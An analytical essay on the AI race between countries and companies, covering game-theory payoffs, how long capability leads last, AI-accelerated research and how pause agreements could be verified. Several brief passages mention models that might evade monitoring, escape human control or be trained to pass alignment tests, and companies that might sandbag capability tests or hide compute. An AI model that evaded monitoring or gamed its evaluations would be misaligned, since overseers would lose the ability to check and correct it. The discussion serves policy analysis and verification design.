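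Most of the argument about which game theory model describes the AI race concerns countries. The usual view is that stopping is too dangerous for either the United States or China, because whichever country continues will dominate the other. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, disputes this with a short calculation.

Suppose that if neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. A side that builds it alone gains *W* if it keeps control and loses *D* if it doesn't. If the chance of losing control is *q*, racing past a rival that has stopped is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. When *q* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*), this is negative and the game is a stag hunt. If a disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the cutoff is 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the cutoff is 1 per cent. One writer quoted in the essay says deterrence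 works only if the risk is "well north of 50%", but the cutoff is that high only if a disaster is no worse than winning is good.

The essay is right that the cutoff doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose to the other side, but the fear of losing does affect how much trust a side needs before it will stop. In the next table, a disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and each side is equally likely to win if both race.

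| Chance that the winner loses control | Trust needed if losing is as bad as winning is good | Trust needed if losing is five times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 12% | 81% | 93% |
| 20% | 44% | 71% |
| 50% | 11% | 27% |

Just above the cutoff, the game is formally a stag hunt, but each side needs to be almost certain that the other will stop racing before it stops too. People who call the race a prisoner's dilemma may therefore be right that both sides will keep racing, even if they are wrong about the payoffs.

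According to the essay, Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or more. Altman has called it "not zero", and Hassabis has said it is probably not negligible. At 10 per cent, the choice between racing and slowing down depends on whether a disaster is more than 9 times as bad as winning is good. Most people would probably say it is far worse than that, since a disaster could kill everyone. But a reader of the essay notes that the person making the decision may value winning differently. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing within their lifetime could see winning quickly as the difference between dying and living for a very long time.

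Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar result with two states that either race, at a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause. They measure the cost of catastrophe, *C*, against the benefit of winning safely, which is worth 1. *W* is now the winner's advantage over the loser, from 0 to 1, and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. For two equally capable states, their formulas give the following ranges for *C*:

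| | Only racing is stable | Both are stable | Only pausing is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.1 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| Smaller advantage, *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.2 | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |

A smaller advantage makes winning less attractive. Greater uncertainty also favours a pause, because cutting corners then does less to improve a state's chances.

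When one state is ahead, its lead can make it more cautious and the other state more reckless. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice, the winner takes all, σ is 0.1 and *C* is 2. The leader prefers to pause whatever the other state does, since it will probably win anyway. The state behind prefers to race whatever the leader does, because racing is its only real chance of winning. It would pause alongside the leader only if *C* were above about 3.6, compared with 1.6 when the two states were equal.

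Roussel and colleagues describe pausing as a moratorium, but in their model a state that pauses gives up speed for complete safety and can still win the race. Their figures are therefore better evidence about careful development than about a ban, under which nobody would win.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumptions of people who want to race, who believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, they argue, a rival might go to war to stop the project. The extremely fast progress needed to produce such an advantage would also make losing control more likely. And the few people in charge of the system would gain the same advantage over their own country, which could end its democracy. Governments that took all three dangers seriously would be in a trust game, in which each would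 prefer that nobody built superintelligence and would race only if it expected others to.

That expectation can still start a race. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it builds superintelligence.

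Katzke and Futerman think monitoring could prevent this even if it were far from perfect, because restraint is so much better than a race. The trust table supports them if the danger is large, but near the cutoff even a small doubt would restart the race.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, is less firm than its title suggests about whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, two countries choose between normal and accelerated development. Both are more likely to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, likewise finds that adding existential risks that build up over time could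 create conditions for cooperation. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) argues that AI development has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, but makes this conditional on the payoffs.

These arguments apply only partly to companies, because two of Katzke and Futerman's three dangers count for less in a company's decision. Losing control of an AI threatens a company as much as a government. But companies such as Google and Anthropic won't fight a war over each other's data centres, and if power ends up with a few people, the winning company's managers may be among them. Governments could therefore be in a trust game while their companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. A government would then have good reason to slow its companies down by law once it trusted the other government to do the same.

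### Finding out which game it is

The developers' beliefs about disaster matter most, but their public statements are weak evidence of what they believe. At Davos in January, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Amodei said "I would prefer that", but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh open their July paper with the exchange.

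Amodei's preference for a joint pause is consistent with both games. Hassabis's answer is more informative, since he was asked to assume that the others would pause. But neither man had to give anything up to answer, and a person can advocate an industry-wide pause while their own company keeps developing AI.

A company's behaviour while a rival is holding back would be better evidence. A competitor that speeds up to take advantage of a training delay like Anthropic's or OpenAI's probably prefers to race past a slower rival. One that slows down too, without a law or a threat forcing it to, is more likely to be in a trust game. One case wouldn't be conclusive, because a company may have too few chips to speed up, or may slow down for unrelated reasons.

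The reward for being first is partly commercial. If customers leave quickly for a slightly better model and don't come back, a rival's progress does a lot of damage and being first is worth a lot. A company loses less by slowing down if the second and third companies keep growing anyway. Sales figures from the months after a rival's release could give a rough estimate of the damage and of the commercial value of being first, but not of the value of a decisive lead, which no company has yet had.

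Detection time would be the easiest of the three to measure. A company could record when each new model first passed agreed tests internally, and an evaluator could compare that date with when competitors found out. If the difference were usually a few days, a company that broke an agreement would gain very little before the others responded. If it were several months, developers might be right not to rely on each other's promises, even if they all sincerely wanted to slow down.

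## How long a lead lasts and whether it can become decisive

A developer that plans to use its lead for safety work needs to know how many months it has, and one that keeps its weights closed needs to know how soon rivals will build a model as good as its own. Outsiders estimate both from test scores, and their estimates range from about two months to ten, depending on the models and tests they compare.

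### Current gaps

The top two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, are very close and have swapped places. They released their latest flagship models about a week apart in November. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, which put OpenAI in front. This was around the introduction of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The pace of improvement in Anthropic's models rose by a similar factor in late 2025, and Anthropic overtook OpenAI.

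The lag of open-weight models is easier to measure because anyone can test them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first scored as high. He uses Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which keeps the same scale over time. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Fable 5.2 had 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind.

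A lag of this kind grows by one day each day until the next release. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Moonshot had already released the model on 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1, so the company was a little closer to the frontier than the 64-day lag suggests.

Other researchers get longer lags. The research group Epoch AI averages over several releases, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's separate index of cyber capabilities. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, on the longest tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person.

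| Comparison | Source | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Index, best open model on 3 December 2026 | Raschka | 93 days |
| Epoch's general index, average since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Length of task, September 2026 | Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| Epoch's cyber index, best open model (GLM-5.3) | Barry | 6–7 months |

The measured lead also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide. This may partly explain why Amodei puts the American lead over China at 6 to 12 months when Kimi looks only three months behind. American companies also have unreleased models.

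It is also unclear whether open models' lag behind closed models is shrinking. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which also uses Artificial Analysis scores, shows the lag falling from a peak of nearly ten months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months more recently. But Epoch AI's latest estimate is slightly longer than its earlier average of three months. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months, though a small error in either rate would change that figure a lot.

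Single capabilities can jump further than these averages. Epoch AI estimated that Claude Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend of earlier models at exploiting software flaws. That doesn't mean Anthropic's nearest rival needed seven months to match it.

Even a developer that stays ahead will see its old capabilities become cheap. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today will cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. Some costs have fallen much faster. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. That is the cost of running a model, and the cost of training one may fall at a different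 rate.

### How rivals catch up

A follower doesn't have to repeat all of the leader's work. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), an essay by two law professors, describes how AI knowledge spreads between companies. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built smaller versions of its R1 model on Meta's open Llama models, and Meta reportedly set up teams to reverse-engineer R1. Companies also poach each other's researchers, who bring their knowledge with them. Distillation can transfer abilities even when the leader publishes nothing.

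Sometimes a rival can reproduce an advance after learning only that the idea works. OpenAI said little about the methods behind o1, its first reasoning model, but the model's release in September 2024 showed rivals that the approach was worth pursuing. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Keeping a method secret therefore gives limited protection to a company that sells the result.

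Public data and methods also help latecomers. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the data sets and model designs that were public in each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. A new developer in 2025 could start with both, but frontier companies may have better private data that it can't download.

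The companies clearly think that sharing information helps their rivals. Anthropic let METR study its research this autumn but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who admitted that publishing data on OpenAI's models would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. Pachocki published the data anyway because he thought shared safety measures were urgent.

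Some technologies leak much less. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the extreme ultraviolet machines that print advanced chips, where leads have lasted for decades. Those leads depend on factories, huge investments and skills that engineers learn on the job. An AI lead based mainly on data centres would resemble those leads more than one based on a clever training method would.

### What keeps a leader ahead

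Frontier training depends less on scale than many outsiders assumed. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. But he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

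How much a follower gains from copying an idea can also depend on its compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses methods that help large training runs much more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a method makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A follower that stole this method but had few chips would gain very little from it.

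Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may also pull ahead in some areas by training their models directly on users' feedback. A developer whose users download the weights and run them privately gets much less of that feedback.

Unreleased models widen the real gap without affecting lags calculated from public releases, as Anthropic's Mythos-class models did this spring.

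### AI that speeds up AI research

AI research agents could matter more than any of these advantages, because they may turn a better model into faster progress towards the next one. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 per cent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that serves models. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices.

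The agents' success rate doubled in seven months, but that doesn't mean research went twice as fast. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and presumably avoid those where the agents would waste their time. The work AI can't do also limits the speedup. If AI did half of all research instantly and none of the rest, research would go only twice as fast.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic for more than 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. They guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards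 Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing.

nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance is the main cause. OpenAI's progress doubled in speed in 2024, before agents were good enough to help much with research. Large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, probably caused that doubling, and Anthropic may have got the same benefit a year later. If so, the speed-up at Anthropic is an example of a method spreading between rivals, and it gives little reason to expect a lead to feed on itself.

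OpenAI's data on pretraining loss appear to show a much larger acceleration. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. At the new rate, a rival three months behind OpenAI has the same gap in loss as a rival 21 months behind had at the old rate.

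That comparison probably exaggerates the value of a lead. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the slope should flatten once OpenAI has used up the backlog. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had similar losses, so most of OpenAI's progress between them came from later stages of training, which loss doesn't measure. Lorica (2026) gives another example in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*: GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

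Broader capability indexes also haven't accelerated the way the loss has. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR researchers' hypothesis that this gap arises because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs. Until someone confirms it, METR's estimate of a doubling is a better guide to the value of a lead than the sevenfold change in loss.

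### A lead in months and a lead in capability

In a simple model of how faster research affects a lead, two developers follow the same path, one three months behind the other. One point of capability is the progress that developers used to make in a month. The leader starts at a speed of 1 point a month, and its speed rises by another 1 point a month for every 12 points it gains, because its models do more of the research. The follower moves at the same speed the leader had at the same level of capability.

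If nothing leaks, the follower reaches each level of capability exactly three months after the leader. But the leader improves by more in each three-month period, so the gap grows from 2.7 points at the start to 7.2 after a year and 19.6 after two years. If research speed didn't depend on capability, the gap would stay the same.

Now suppose the follower also recovers a fraction λ of the gap each month by copying. The leader's better models make its own research faster than the follower's by one-twelfth of the gap each month, while copying gives the follower λ times the gap. The two effects combine as follows:

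change in the gap per month = (1/12 − λ) × gap.

The gap grows if less than about 8.3 per cent of it leaks each month, and shrinks if more does.

| Leakage per month | Gap after 1 year (points) | Gap after 2 years (points) | Lead after 2 years (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 19.6 | 3.0 |
| 5% | 4.0 | 5.9 | 0.8 |
| 8.3% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| 15% | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The last column uses Raschka's method, which measures the lead as the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. With 5 per cent leakage, the lead falls from three months to less than one while the gap in capability more than doubles. A chart of lags in days would show the follower catching up even though its models were falling further behind in capability.

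The balance between leakage and feedback today is uncertain, but recent estimates allow a rough guess. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's findings that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7 in November. They also consider a figure of 1.2 for May. At twice the old speed, Anthropic would have gained about 12 points of capability in those six months, so each point would have added roughly 0.04 points a month to its speed. Leakage of more than about 4 per cent of the gap a month would keep the gap from growing. A follower that could copy half of a fixed gap in a year would be recovering about 6 per cent a month. On these numbers copying still outpaces feedback, though not by much, and it would fall behind if each new point of capability began to add more speed than the last.

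Research speed could also hit a ceiling. If a shortage of chips held both developers to 4 points a month, a follower three months behind would end up 12 points behind and stay there unless something leaked. Arbel and Tokson expect competitors to catch up soon after their own systems begin improving themselves, unless self-improvement brings exponential returns. In this model, the follower's self-improvement only stops the lead, measured in months, from growing. To catch up, the follower also needs leakage, more chips than the leader, or a leader whose progress slows. A leader with more chips would extend its lead in both months and points.

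### Whether capability gives control

If the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts are right, a follower will have little time to catch up. Lifland and colleagues now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Recent progress surprised them, because in August even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November.

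If both milestones come within a year, a lead of three or four months could cover much of the time between them. But a decisive lead probably requires progress to keep accelerating after AI takes over the research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says the METR report made him much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. Research has already doubled in speed without running short of compute for experiments, which rules out the strictest theories about bottlenecks, but a shortage could still appear later.

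The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether the first developer to reach some level of AI could dominate the rest. They think a developer may have to be far ahead, at level 30, say, when its competitors are at level 15, whereas people who want to race tend to imagine a level at which AI can overpower even AI one level below. They also cite work on earlier general-purpose technologies which suggests that military strength would still depend on large numbers of weapons such as drones.

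Present gaps between models are too small to give the leader control over its rivals. Epoch AI compares the average gap between open and closed models to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and a company with GPT-5.5 could not have dictated terms to rivals with GPT-5. At today's speed, twice the old one, a three-month lead is worth about six months of progress at the old speed. If control over rivals required two years of progress at the old speed, the leader would need a 12-month lead at today's speed, or a three-month lead at eight times the old speed. Nobody knows whether two years is the right figure, but the length of lead needed depends heavily on how much further progress accelerates.

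A large lead could also disappear through theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that AI companies are generally thought to reach only the second or third of RAND's five levels of security, so a determined state could probably steal their weights. Lifland and colleagues also expect that if a company trains AI researchers of this kind soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. Their forecast therefore supports a short period of great danger more than a secure lead for whoever trains them first. Theft would help a state less if it had too few chips to run many copies of the model, and it wouldn't help a commercial rival with no spies.

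Rivals could also sabotage the leader before its lead became decisive, which is an assumption behind MAIM. Even a leader that avoided sabotage would need a way to turn capability into control. Arbel and Tokson argue that a country could secure a lasting win in an AI race only by conquering its competitor, permanently destroying its ability to do AI research, or frightening it into submission. They doubt that even very advanced AI could neutralise China's nuclear forces, many of which are not on networks that an attacker could reach.

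A company is even further from that kind of power. In June, Anthropic had a model well ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, and it still obeyed the Commerce Department's order within hours. Anthropic may never have wanted to resist, but its lead gave it no obvious way to. A government that took over the leading company could combine that lead with an army and an intelligence service.

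These doubts are convincing for a lead of a few months at current speeds, but less so if research becomes ten times as fast, because three months would then bring as much progress as two and a half years did before. A leader might also gain control through software, without new factories. If it could secretly disrupt its rivals' training runs, it might hold them back long enough to build everything else it needed. Nobody has shown that this is possible against well-defended rivals, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't rule out a decisive advantage, and call the likelihood of a large enough lead an open question.

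### What to measure

An evaluator could measure the real lead in months by comparing companies' internal test dates. The same dates would also show how quickly a broken agreement is discovered. Publishing only the differences between the dates would help rivals less than publishing the scores.

Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research takes longer. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic got a one-off boost from reinforcement learning, the company's progress should continue at roughly its present speed. If better models are driving the research, progress should keep getting faster. Another year of test scores should show fairly well which explanation is right, provided the tests stay hard enough. Davidson wants companies to publish data on algorithmic progress that would help show whether self-improvement can accelerate without more compute.

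Leakage is harder to observe because companies rarely say where they got an idea. An evaluator with access to several companies could record when each began using an important unpublished method. If the others typically adopted it within two months of the first, no company could stay far ahead on methods alone. A typical delay of two years would make a growing lead much more likely.

Researchers could study control directly through cyber exercises in which one team attacks a realistic network with the newest model and another defends it with a model three, six or twelve months older. If the defenders coped with a six-month disadvantage, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's view that domination takes a very large lead would look stronger. If they lost badly at three months, even the gap between today's leading companies could matter a great deal. The exercises wouldn't test nuclear forces or drone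 factories, but a company with a short lead would have to rely mainly on software.

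## Whether rivals can check each other

A developer that slows down under an agreement needs to find out quickly if a rival has not slowed down. Late discovery makes cheating worthwhile, and in a fast race a two-month delay may be enough to ruin the agreement. Anyone checking compliance would have to watch four activities, some much easier for outsiders to see than others.

| Activity | What a checker could look for | What stays hard to see |
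|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Thousands of chips working together for weeks | Runs spread over many sites |
| Experiments | Smaller jobs on the same chips | Which jobs improve capability |
| Algorithmic research | Staff, code and test results | Ideas that need few chips |
| Internal use of unreleased models | Company logs of which model did which job | That the model exists at all |

Internal use may matter most, because a company can speed up its research with a new model long before releasing it. The pretraining loss charts that Anthropic published on 4 December ended with three unreleased models from August, September and November, according to the Chinese report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released. A rival that tracked only releases would not have known about the August model for at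 least three months.

### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in making promises about pace verifiable, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) reports that the company has put this idea into practice by giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is talking to Hugging Face.

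METR has six people working at Anthropic, with company equipment, desks and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into each category. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

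The first results came out on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. A rival in an agreement with Anthropic would badly want to know that, but would have learned it 113 days late. A team with orders to report violations at once could presumably be much faster.

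METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss in its study of Anthropic's research. Most of that evidence is redacted, so rivals have to trust METR's judgement, which may be good enough for a simple commitment. For example, someone OpenAI trusts could confirm that Anthropic waited 60 days, and OpenAI wouldn't need to see Anthropic's training methods.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can be trusted to check Anthropic. METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to decline the audit. He also thinks METR has too few people, and points out that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Anthropic's promise not to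 veto findings addresses only a small part of these concerns. A law could address more of them by giving evaluators a right of entry and paying them from public funds. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal on government support for evaluators by 15 December.

Evaluators may also lack a reliable way to measure whether a model is safe. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control, and companies may have trained their models to do well on the alignment tests. Her objection applies to a promise that a model is safe, but much less to a promise not to use the model for research before a certain date, which six people with access to the logs could probably check.

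### Chips and data centres

A registry would record the path of each advanced chip from the factory to its owner, much like the tracking in Plan A. Inspectors would then compare the registry with what they found in declared data centres. They would notice chips missing from a known site, but not chips that had never entered the registry.

A location check tests whether a chip is where its owner says. A server at a known place sends the chip a request that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. This could expose a smuggler who had moved chips from Southeast Asia to Beijing. It wouldn't show what the chips were computing, or whether a company in Beijing was using chips in Southeast Asia over the internet.

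The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes four ways to check what chips are doing without revealing a company's secrets. The weak points in the table are my own assessment.

| Method | How it works | Likely weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Metering | Devices in the data centre record things like power draw, which indicate the type of work | Different kinds of work can look alike |
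| Mechanisms in the chip | Secure hardware vouches for how the chip's owner used it | The owner can tamper with the chip |
| Spot checks | A system re-runs a small sample of jobs to see whether the results match | It sees only declared jobs |
| AI inspectors | A trusted AI reads sensitive records, gives a minimal answer and loses its memory | Both sides have to trust the same AI |

Reinforcement learning may be particularly hard to distinguish from serving customers by metering power, because the model spends much of its time producing answers in both cases. Random spot checks can work well for jobs a company has declared. If 1 per cent of those jobs were false, 300 checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But the checks would find nothing in a data centre the company hadn't declared.

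None of the four methods is mature. According to IFP, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, even by some optimistic counts. The equipment is also expensive. A rack of the latest AI hardware can cost over $3 million, and a good cluster for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions.

### Employees and spies

Employees can report things that meters don't record, such as an order to label capability research as safety work. California's SB 53 protects employees who report their company because they reasonably believe it is creating a catastrophic danger or breaking the law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which has been before Congress since May 2025, would strengthen protection nationally.

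Whistleblowing works better when many people know the secret. If each person who knows has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it within a year, a project known to 100 people has an 87 per cent chance of being exposed that year, while one known to ten has an 18 per cent chance. As AI takes over research, a company may need fewer people for a secret project.

Intelligence agencies can look for undeclared data centres. IFP wants them to combine spies and intercepted messages with satellite images, infrared sensors and records of chip sales, much as they track nuclear material. Heat and power use can reveal a large site but not a better algorithm.

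### A compute limit after three years

Many AI rules use training compute as a rough measure of danger. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warned in early 2025 that nearly every major regulation in force or in draft was based on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the main source of progress. Kaplan's disclosures about Anthropic's fairly small training runs and the importance of better algorithms make that assumption harder to defend. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so most of this year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, would not qualify.

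*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, developers could build increasingly capable models within a limit of 10²⁶ operations.

| | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What 10²⁶ operations achieve, measured in today's operations | 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.2 × 10²⁸ |
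| Operations needed to match a model that takes 10²⁶ today | 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| H100 chips needed to train that model in 90 days | 13,000 | 2,200 | 360 | 60 |

After three years, a developer could train a model within the limit that would take 216 times as much compute today. To hold capability steady, regulators would have to halve the limit about every four and a half months. The last row assumes that the chips run at full speed, so a real developer would need two or three times as many. Even so, inspectors would eventually have to look for a few cabinets of chips instead of warehouses.

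The sixfold rate may not apply to small clusters. Patel and Han measured gains from public data and model designs that multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, a fixed limit would permit only about seven times as much after three years. But they tested only pretraining, and their small models would miss much of the benefit of the improvements Davidson discusses, which mainly help large runs. A limit could also slow algorithmic progress by preventing the large experiments that reveal such improvements.

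backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, thinks Kaplan's figures are bad news for Plan A, which would publish algorithmic advances and rely on monitoring chips. At sixfold a year, the 1.5 per cent of chips that Plan A expects to miss could do in a little over two years what the world's whole stock does now. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that much depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, as he guesses, and newer methods are three times as efficient, an equally good model would still take 10²⁶. That is a large run for now, but the table suggests it won't stay large for long.

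### What else to limit

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has suggested common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on loss would account for improvements in pretraining algorithms.

Kaplan mainly objects that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A limit on loss alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could create new alignment risks. Companies also measure loss on different data, so a shared limit would need a shared test that nobody had trained on.

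Kaplan would instead combine tests of a finished model's capabilities with measures of how well it can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building its successor. Evaluators inside the companies would help check the results. This comes closer to measuring the danger itself, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face adds that better surrounding software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A company could therefore make a model look weaker by testing it with poor software. Capability tests also come after at least part of the training, when the company already has the model.

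Regulators could limit the speed of research directly. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job on their chips, classify it, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the figures. In one example, capability research falls from 66 to 20 per cent of a company's compute, and the share used to serve customers rises to 51 per cent. In the AI Futures Project blog version, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

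Because the cap is a share of a company's compute, the amount it allows would grow as the company bought more chips. If a company's total compute doubled every year, a cut from 66 to 15 per cent would be undone in a little over two years. Companies could also rent chips through someone else or mislabel their research. Dean and Larsen say their basic method couldn't withstand determined cheating, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all the company's compute, a cheater under a 15 per cent cap could use 21 per cent, two-fifths more than an honest rival.

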